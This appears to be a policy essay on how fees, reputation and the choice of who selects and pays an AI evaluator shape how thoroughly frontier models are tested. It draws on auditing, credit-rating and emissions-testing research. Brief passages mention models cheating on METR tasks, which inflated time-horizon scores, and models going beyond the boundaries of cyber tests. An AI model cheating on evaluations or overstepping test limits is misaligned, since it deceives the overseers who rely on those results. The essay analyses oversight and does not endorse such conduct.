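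Even on a fixed fee, an AI evaluator has more reason to finish the protocol than to test beyond it. The client can see whether the evaluator finished the protocol on time and can hire it again if it did, so the prospect of repeat work acts as a small bonus for finishing. The client would find it much harder to tell whether a good evaluator would have tried something else. A bonus for early delivery would make the problem worse, because each week of open-ended testing would then cost the evaluator the bonus as well as the staff time.

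Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another. A developer could do the same by hiring one firm to run the protocol and a second for open-ended testing. The second firm couldn't use a completed checklist to excuse poor testing, although it could still put little effort into the work.

### When reputation is worth protecting

The calculation depends heavily on L, and for most firms a large part of L is reputation. *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) explains why some auditors have more reputation at stake than others. It defines audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. An evaluator that tests only what the specification requires discovers less, even if it is honest about what it finds.

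DeAngelo argues that an auditor expects future profits from each client it keeps, which gives it a reason to please that client. But it also has a reason to be strict, because it would lose profits from some of its other clients if it became known for going easy. Auditors with many clients, none of them dominant, should therefore do better audits.

Few companies build frontier AI models, so evaluators of those models cannot have many clients. METR lists five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR takes no fees, but a hypothetical commercial firm might have those five as clients, each worth $1 million in future business. If the firm missed a flaw in one client's model, it would lose $4 million if all four others left, which is just enough to justify the extra week, but only $2 million if two left, which is not enough.

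It is also unclear why the others would leave. A developer that wants a favourable report with little trouble might prefer an evaluator known for staying within the specification. Developers have a reason to avoid such an evaluator only if investors, customers or regulators stop believing its reports, and those readers are poorly placed to judge the reports. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark scores as stand-ins for abilities that consumers cannot assess directly. Someone who cannot assess the model will also find it hard to tell a thorough evaluation from a narrow one.

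*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), prompted by the collapse of highly rated mortgage securities, examines when this kind of discipline fails for credit rating agencies. In its model, investors do not know whether an agency is committed to honesty or behaves honestly only when that is profitable. Their trust grows when its ratings prove right and falls when a highly rated product defaults. Reputation keeps an opportunistic agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time it can.

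By this reasoning, a large consulting firm such as Accenture has more reason to be careful than a small commercial firm that only evaluates AI, because a scandal could damage the larger firm's other business. But the comparison with rating agencies is imperfect, because the agency in the model knowingly gives a bad product a good rating, and everyone can see a default. An evaluator that tests only what the contract specifies has said nothing false. Its reputation suffers only if someone discovers the flaw and shows that a reasonable evaluator would have found it, even though the contract never mentioned it. The invented 20% chance therefore seems high, and a lower chance would raise the threshold further.

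### Paying for work that the client cannot see

Paying for the extra week lowers the threshold more than any other change in the table, from $3.5 million to $0.5 million. That row assumes that the firm does the work. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2016) studies the case where nobody can observe a rating agency's effort. Paying the agency for its time is not enough, since it can take the money and do little. In the paper's model, the best contracts make the agency's pay depend on the rating it gives and on how the investment turns out, because a careful agency is more likely to be right.

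Suppose, in the same example, that the contract pays $60,000 for the week, but the firm can do a token week's work for $10,000, with a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The token week leaves the firm with $50,000, less an expected $1,000 from the risk of finding the flaw. A proper week uses up the whole payment and costs the firm another $10,000 on average, because it is more likely to find the flaw. So the token week is $59,000 better before counting L. A proper week reduces the expected loss from a missed flaw by 0.02L and a token week by only 0.002L. The proper week is therefore better for the firm only if 0.018L exceeds $59,000, or L exceeds about $3.3 million, so almost all of the improvement is lost. Paying for open-ended testing achieves much more if someone can check the work, for example by repeating part of it.

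The client could instead pay a bonus for each confirmed serious flaw. If L were zero and the firm paid for the week itself, the bonus would have to exceed $700,000, more than the entire fee, to make the week worthwhile, because the firm would have a 10% chance of earning it and would need to make up $70,000. The bonus would also tempt the firm to exaggerate minor problems, so someone independent would have to confirm each flaw. OpenAI's rule that compensation never depends on results would forbid such a bonus, though the rule is sensible because it prevents a developer from paying for favorable results.

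Rewarding accuracy has another drawback. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh found that the contracts that best encourage effort at the start also make a rating agency slow to admit that an earlier rating was wrong. An AI evaluator on similar terms might be reluctant to reopen a report after the developer updates the model, when a second look would be most useful.

### Evaluators with a mission

Nonprofit evaluators seem to avoid much of this problem. METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about AI's capabilities and risks "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes." Donors fund an organisation like that to do work such as an extra week of testing. It has no fee income to lose, and a serious finding helps it raise money and recruit, so if donors cover the $60,000, the week pays even when L is zero.

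The theory supports this view too. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage works because people will do some unmeasured work without a bonus. People who join a safety nonprofit for a salary well below what AI companies offer have shown that they care about more than pay. An evaluator staffed by such people may need only freedom and time, and elaborate incentives could get in its way.

METR's record with Anthropic is good evidence for the argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated AI research, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey's sample size, framing and questions made its results weak evidence about the overall level of risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked one way in which AI could substantially speed up research. Anthropic kept working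 with METR. In mid-August it began giving METR internal data for another assessment, and by mid-October it had also started giving a METR team employee-like access. In this case, at least, the 30% chance of losing the client looks too high.

However, one relationship cannot settle the matter, and a nonprofit still has things to lose, most importantly access, which no donor can replace. Gyges says METR's staff will know that Anthropic can remove them "if they don't play nice".

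Government evaluators face the same difficulty where testing is voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. The companies may not have been reacting to anything the institute had found, and the government said in an answer of 3 December, published as *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment and has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. But a state institute that depends on invitations still has to consider whether developers will invite it again, much as a nonprofit does.

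Free computing from developers, which METR also uses for general research, creates another tie. Gyges argues that tokens are the companies' main product and that those METR receives are worth many millions of dollars, so refusing cash while accepting tokens does not make it financially independent. A developer has influence over METR even if it never intends to use it, because withdrawing the tokens after a dispute could end unrelated research.

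Evaluators' own career prospects may also discourage extra tests. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies, and that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives." METR refuses donations from frontier AI company employees, but its own staff might still go on to work at those companies. For many of them, the best-paid alternative is probably a company whose models they test, which gives them a reason not to antagonize it by finding a flaw, even if their current employer would welcome the finding. However, a developer might want to hire the person who found a flaw that its own staff had missed.

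METR also has few people. According to Gyges, it tells the press that it has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models. If they spend a week on one developer's model, they can't spend it on another's, even when a donor is paying. The more an evaluator cares about its mission, the more it will want to spend that week on work whose results somebody will act on.

### Whether anyone acts on a finding

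The best evidence on how companies respond is discouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings about frontier models and classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of those 179 findings (86%).

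A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the outsiders, would therefore appear in the 86%. The true response rate must be at least 14% and could be much higher, particularly for a contracted evaluator that can explain a problem to the developer's engineers before release.

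Even so, the rate matters considerably to a mission-driven evaluator. Such an evaluator might value a fix in itself at M dollars. With the original figures and L set to zero, if every report leads to a fix, M works just like the bonus for a confirmed flaw, and the week is worthwhile if M exceeds $700,000. If only 14% of reports lead to a fix, M must exceed about $5 million. An evaluator that cares a great deal about safety could still decide that it would do more good by spending the week on something else.

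An evaluator that wants recognition also gains less when developers don't credit it for the fixes its findings led to. Even when its report leads to a safer model, it has nothing to show donors or future clients unless the developer says so. Developers could change this with little effort by recording which outside findings they acted on and what they did.

Governments can also act on findings, though the Belfer Center's results here are not much better. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The researchers suggest formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the remedies, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

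METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came too late for that study, but it shows how much attention a finding can attract. Although METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the explanation, but it warned that progress on messier tasks might be slower. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

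The result surprised some people at METR. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher, went further than METR's formal review and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Many readers came to expect powerful AI sooner. NPR reported that the assessment had prompted calls for new regulation, and Mowshowitz backed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

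In Britain it led Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, to formally ask Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the redacted material. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

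For a nonprofit that wants to influence policy, attention of this kind could be worth far more than the $200,000 in the example. METR could attract it only because it had the right to publish its main conclusions. If it had been able to report only to Anthropic, any effect would have depended on how Anthropic chose to respond. Anthropic had also invited METR to study these questions, so its tolerance of an uncomfortable answer is encouraging but is weaker evidence of how a developer would treat an evaluator that raised uncomfortable issues uninvited.

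## Choosing who selects and pays the evaluator

A developer usually chooses its evaluator and provides the money, the access or both, so it can invite a different evaluator next time if it dislikes an unrequested finding. Someone else could choose or pay the evaluator, and researchers in India have tested what happens when someone else does both.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, an audit firm may not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification.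 Despite these rules, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how they changed this system for two years with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to new rules and left the other 240 to hire and pay auditors as before.

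Duflo and colleagues assigned each of the 233 factories a randomly chosen auditor, which the factory had to accept. They paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These repeats, called back-checks, were usually done within a couple of weeks.

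In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, so that they could average the gaps across pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

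Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old rules. The auditors of these factories did not know their work might be checked. They had reported that 93% of the factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% of the factories exceeded it.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
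| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work rather than from better auditors.

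The factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost of the whole reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

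One limit of the experiment as a guide to AI evaluation is that the researchers introduced the changes as a bundle, because they had too few factories to test each change separately and expected some to fail alone. A factory that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one whoever pays the fee, and an auditor whose work nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing more. The accuracy bonuses probably had their own effect, since reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when they began, but this was a comparison over time and not part of the randomized design. A client who copies only the central pool, for example, should not expect the full result.

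The more important limit here is that Duflo and colleagues measured false reporting, not narrow testing. The bonuses depended on a fixed list of nine measurements, so an auditor who took all nine accurately and ignored an unlisted chemical would have earned the top rate. The new rules rewarded honest reporting, but an evaluator who tests only what the specification requires is already honest. Selecting and paying auditors independently should also make them less afraid of unwelcome discoveries in general, but the experiment did not test that.

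### Cars, bonds and websites

Studies of other private certifiers help separate the effect of choosing the certifier from the effect of paying it. Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested and can take them to any licensed station, often a garage that also does repairs. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station earns the same fee whether the car passes or fails. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. It compared stations with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

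Each extra competitor raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. That is small against an average pass rate of 93%, but Bennett and colleagues calculate that one more competitor leads a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that should fail. Competition had no such effect at stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and utilities, and little effect on cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to manipulate. Both patterns suggest that stations were passing cars that should have failed in order to keep customers. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

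So a fixed fee does not protect an evaluator's judgement if the client can switch evaluators and has other business to offer. The study also suggests that training and funding more AI evaluators, as many people in the field want to do, could make evaluators more accommodating if developers still choose among them, because competition would increase. In New York, new stations responded most strongly to competition, and the first competitor had a larger effect than later ones.

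Bond ratings provide evidence on whether it matters who pays the evaluator. Standard & Poor's, which rates how likely borrowers are to repay, charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring higher fees. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the change saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest,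 in 1974 dollars.

However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more non-public information. He found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults after the change to issuer-pay. This matters for AI because an evaluator with a distant relationship to the developer may be independent but poorly informed.

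Having someone other than the tested company pay doesn't remove every bias either. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* compares three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors, and finds neither method consistently stricter or more accurate. Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings lean towards the interests of the investors who pay, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors can counteract this.

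A study of website seals comes closest to letter-only testing. TRUSTe charged websites for a seal meant to reassure visitors. Such a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

that is, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked this with data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail that followed, and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, Edelman found that 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. The seal did not make sites worse. Bad sites had more use for it, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out.

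TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both accounts may be correct, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices and SiteAdvisor tested for a wider range of harms. Edelman pointed out that a site could send hundreds of emails a week to people who registered and still qualify for the seal. TRUSTe could therefore apply its rules carefully and still mislead visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. BBBOnLine, a competing scheme that also charged the sites it certified, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its seal did carry some useful information. The usefulness of a seal therefore depends on what the certifier has to check as well as on who pays.

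### When the developer chooses and pays

For AI, the simplest arrangement is for the developer to hire an evaluator as it would any other contractor. This requires no new institution or public money, and a developer that wants to learn about a particular risk can hire the best specialist directly. By Bonsall's reasoning, the evaluator may also learn more from a client when they have a contract and a continuing relationship.

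An evaluator's incentives are worst when the developer selects and pays it, because it can lose both its fee and future work by looking for trouble. Brundage and colleagues warn that when evaluators compete for developers' contracts, the work can turn into "rubber stamping". They propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between developers and evaluators, and standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable evaluator. These measures would make the conflict of interest easier to see and remove some of its causes, but the developer could still decline to renew the contract.

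Few people defend this as a permanent arrangement. Even Anthropic, which is paying Accenture directly, says the money should come from elsewhere. The arrangement is a reasonable way to get a specific question answered quickly, provided the published report explains who chose and paid the evaluator and what the evaluator left out.

### When the evaluator declines payment

METR and Transluce already refuse fees from the developers they evaluate, and their donors value discoveries that nobody requested. Having someone other than the developer pay a commercial firm would not give that firm the same motive to look for such discoveries.

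But refusing the fee leaves the choice of evaluator with the developer. The New York stations could not earn a higher fee by passing a car, yet they still became more lenient when drivers could go elsewhere. For a nonprofit, the incentive is access to unreleased models, as repair business was for the garages, and refusing a fee does not secure that access.

The cost falls on donors, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Brundage and colleagues say that outside evaluators generally have only a fraction of the computing power, staff and specialised tools that developers' own teams have. An evaluator short of all three may keep to the protocol simply because it has nothing left for further work.

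### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When the proposal was written, the top companies were each spending $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the average audit fees of large American companies. The Frontier Model Forum could organise the first contributions, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

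Under this plan, the fund would pay evaluators, so an evaluator would not lose a fee by upsetting a developer. The fund could also pay for time to investigate things outside the protocol, which in the earlier worked example did more than any other single change to make extra testing worthwhile. A fund that answers partly to the public has much more reason to pay for that time than an individual developer, which the evaluator may embarrass.

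The plan's weak point is access. A developer that has paid its share could still give the fund's evaluator a poor version of the model, or only a few days with it. To guard against this, Koivula and Tlaie ask for sufficient access, a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Such sanctions would be hard to impose through a voluntary fund, since a company that objected could leave and withdraw its contribution. The contributors also share an interest in undemanding evaluations, so the choice of board members would matter a great deal.

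A compulsory levy would solve the problem of companies leaving. Brundage and colleagues list it among several alternatives, along with payment by insurers, regulators or business customers in high-risk industries. They think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion, but they recommend no particular funding model because there is little evidence about any of them.

They do think insurers deserve special attention, because an insurer that covers a developer loses money if it underestimates the risk. An insurer might therefore pay for a search beyond the protocol for commercial reasons. But it would mainly care about harms that its policy covers, and Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks could be systemic and global, which makes them much harder to insure than car accidents. Investor-paid rating agencies are also a reason for caution, since they seem to have acquired their new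 customers' biases.

### Government evaluators

A government can employ evaluators itself. Their salaries then do not depend on a developer's fee, and they can examine material that a private firm could not legally see, such as classified information about weapons. Taxpayers pay for this. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had substantially less.

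Public evaluators already have considerable official support. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, formed an international network of public evaluators in 2024, partly to run joint tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers which evaluations governments should design themselves and which they should leave to contractors, grant-funded researchers or the AI companies. It favours a mixture, with public tools and accreditation to help private evaluators.

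Government staff have their own motives. According to Brundage and colleagues, public institutes often specialise in the risks that matter most to their governments, so they may give little attention to a risk that no ministry worries about. With a legal right of access, the institutes would no longer depend on developers' invitations. That right is the main thing a government could give its own evaluators that a donor could not.

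A second part of the Gujarat study shows why even well-placed public inspectors may achieve little. Duflo and colleagues hired recently retired staff of the pollution regulator to inspect some factories about four times a year instead of two. The regulator cited these factories for more violations and threatened more of them with closure, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. A government that pays for more AI testing should therefore also decide what will happen after a bad result, or its evaluators will have little reason to look for one.

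### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator can instead leave the testing to private organisations and decide which of them tests which developer. Duflo and colleagues recommended this to Gujarat after their experiment, along with fixed payments and back-checks. Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run funding pools among the options they think deserve particular attention. Assignment changes the evaluator's position more than a pooled fund does, because the developer can't stop the payment or switch to a more agreeable evaluator.

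It also needs a law, an office able to make the assignments, and a duty on developers to admit the evaluator they are assigned. The money could come from a levy. A law that requires an audit but lets the audited company pick the auditor, as the old system in Gujarat did, would provide only part of this.

The most serious objection is that very few organisations can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that evaluators specialising in frontier AI safety have only a few hundred full-time employees between them. Most private evaluators also have a speciality, so a random draw could easily give SecureBio's biosecurity researchers a question about deception. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for the shortage by requiring companies that sign it to obtain independent evaluations to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators.

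The Gujarat study provides little evidence on this problem, because all the auditors there were certified for the same routine measurements and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. An AI evaluator has to learn how a developer's models, tools and records work, and one new to the developer may spend most of a short assignment doing so.

Losing skill through random assignment matters less if the more skilled evaluator would rarely do open-ended testing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a specialist has a 10% chance of finding a hidden flaw in an extra week of such testing and a less experienced evaluator has a 4% chance. If the developer chooses the specialist, and the specialist does the extra week less than 40% of the time, a less experienced evaluator who always does it would be more likely to find the flaw. But random assignment does not guarantee that anyone will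 do the extra week, and it would be a mistake if the gap in skill were large enough.

The evaluator is protected because the developer does not choose it, so the selection does not have to be random. Random assignment suited an experiment and prevents favouritism, but a regulator could instead keep a list of qualified organisations for each kind of risk and pick from it by skill, or draw at random where several are equally good. It could also assign a team from more than one organisation, which Brundage and colleagues suggest where no single evaluator has all the necessary expertise. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a conflict of interest or a security problem, but could not name the replacement. If only one organisation in the world is qualified, the law mainly stops the developer from refusing it.

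Assignments should also last long enough to make it worthwhile for evaluators to learn about the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor must get to know a complicated client. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period so they don't become dependent on one company. A term of several years that the developer cannot renew would partly achieve both aims.

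An assigned evaluator may still do only what the specification requires. If its next assignment comes from a random draw, it gains nothing by being thorough. The accuracy bonuses that helped in Gujarat work only for readings that someone else can repeat. A regulator that chooses evaluators by skill can read their past reports and give more work to those that made useful findings outside the protocol. Under the present system, the developer may be the one reading those reports, and it may count such findings against the evaluator.

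## Writing a scope that reaches past the fixed protocol

Whether a regulator, a developer or an industry fund chooses the evaluator, it still has to specify what the evaluator must do. If the specification is too narrow, even an independent and well-paid evaluator can satisfy it and miss the most important fault. This has happened with cars and card terminals, and it could easily happen under a New York law on hiring software.

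### Three tests that missed the point

To sell a diesel car in the United States, Volkswagen had to show that the car emitted no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile on a standard driving cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that the car follows on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen ran most of these tests itself, and the Environmental Protection Agency repeated some of them. The cars passed because their software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. The law already banned such software, but the required test could not detect it.

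The people who exposed the cars had no duty to test them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit funded mainly by foundations, paid engineers at West Virginia University to fit three diesel cars with portable instruments and drive them on ordinary roads. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit on the standard cycle in a California state laboratory, so repeating the required test would not have revealed the excess emissions.

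Volkswagen cheated, but a product can also pass its tests and fail its purpose without any fraud. Before a manufacturer could sell a card-payment terminal for use in British shops, it had to pay a laboratory to evaluate how well the terminal resisted tampering. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), the Cambridge computer scientists Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two approved and widely used terminals. The individual defences mostly worked as intended, but the connection between the customer's card and the terminal's processor was poorly protected, and with many British cards the PIN travelled along it unencrypted. On one model, a bent paperclip was enough to tap the connection without setting off the defences.

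The three did this as academic research, not for a manufacturer or a bank. They blamed the failure partly on the incentives of laboratories that depend on manufacturers for work. The laboratories' reports were not public, so outsiders could not tell whether the testers had checked only what the requirements specified or had carelessly missed something the requirements covered.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer or the software's vendor normally pays. The city's rules require little more than a calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

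impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum and does not make the employer stop using software with low ones. An auditor need not examine age or disability, or whether the software picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group.

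Researchers found problems even with the publication of these ratios. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. The employers without reports had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide that the law does not cover their software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's publicly funded auditors reported on the city's enforcement. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Neither the researchers nor the state's auditors tested the software, so their findings are evidence of a weak specification and weak enforcement. Nobody has yet shown that a particular tool passed its audit and then discriminated.

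None of the people who looked further in these cases worked for the company that made the product, which is a reason to fund outsiders. But the engineers in West Virginia could get a Jetta without asking Volkswagen. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model, so their agreement with the developer has to allow them to test beyond the fixed protocol.

### What fixed protocols do well

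Evaluators still need a fixed protocol so that results can be compared across models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. Even this modest claim would have no clear meaning if the two models had taken different tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about METR's time horizons. METR uses the same tasks and scoring method for every model in a batch. When it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models with the new setup, so readers could attribute a difference in scores to the models.

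The Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards already makes evaluators' results hard to compare. More open-ended testing would make comparison harder. An evaluator that spends four days on open-ended testing of one developer's model and one day on another's will probably find more flaws in the first, even if the two models are equally safe. A regulator that punished the first developer on that evidence would be punishing it for having its model tested more thoroughly.

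Fairness also requires that a company can find out in advance what it must do. A car maker can design an engine to meet a limit on a known test cycle, and a court can decide whether the engine met it. A standard of "safe in the evaluator's opinion" gives the car maker little to design to and the court little to judge by. A fixed protocol also protects the evaluator, who can refuse a client's request to try another scoring rule by pointing to the one they agreed on.

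Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If each extra test has a 5% chance of making a safe model look dangerous, an evaluator that runs 20 independent tests on a safe model has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of raising at least one false alarm. If each alarm could delay a release, developers would have good reason to resist extra tests, even if they sincerely wanted to know about real flaws.

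A fixed list of tests also lets both sides estimate the staff time, the computing bill and the end date. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, strongly favour giving evaluators wide access inside developers, but acknowledge that hosting them takes time and may slow or displace other work. This would burden a small developer more than it would OpenAI.

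Some tests can also hurt people outside the laboratory. In 2026, models went beyond the intended boundaries of several AI cyber tests, and OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees on scope and stop conditions with outside testers. An evaluator should not be able to remove such boundaries on its own to pursue an interesting idea.

These are strong arguments for keeping a fixed protocol, but they do not show that it should be the whole evaluation. After the Volkswagen scandal broke in September 2015, the EPA kept the standard cycle as the basis for approving cars, but told manufacturers that it might also test for hidden software under other conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. Manufacturers still knew the limit they had to satisfy, but could no longer predict every test. The same division would suit AI evaluation. Results from the fixed protocol can support comparisons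 and decisions about thresholds, while a discovery made outside it can start an investigation without immediately counting as a failure.

### A better list

The easiest improvement is to state what each test is for. OpenAI distinguishes evaluations that try to find the most a model can do, those that compare models, and those that test safeguards. To find the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably choose. To compare models, it should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant. To test safeguards, it should use the strongest credible attack. A specification that names one standard harness for all three suits only the comparison, as GPT-6 Astra's game scores showed. If the specification states each test's purpose, the evaluator at least has to explain how its set-up serves that purpose.

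A list can also require checks for known ways a result can mislead. For example, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successful runs and METR stopped counting those in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A requirement to review successful runs would oblige any evaluator to look for such cheating.

But the list still depends on what its author can foresee, and OpenAI says its playbook does not settle how to evaluate misalignment. The playbook's checks would not have helped an evaluator who met a new kind of fault in a model that seemed to perform well.

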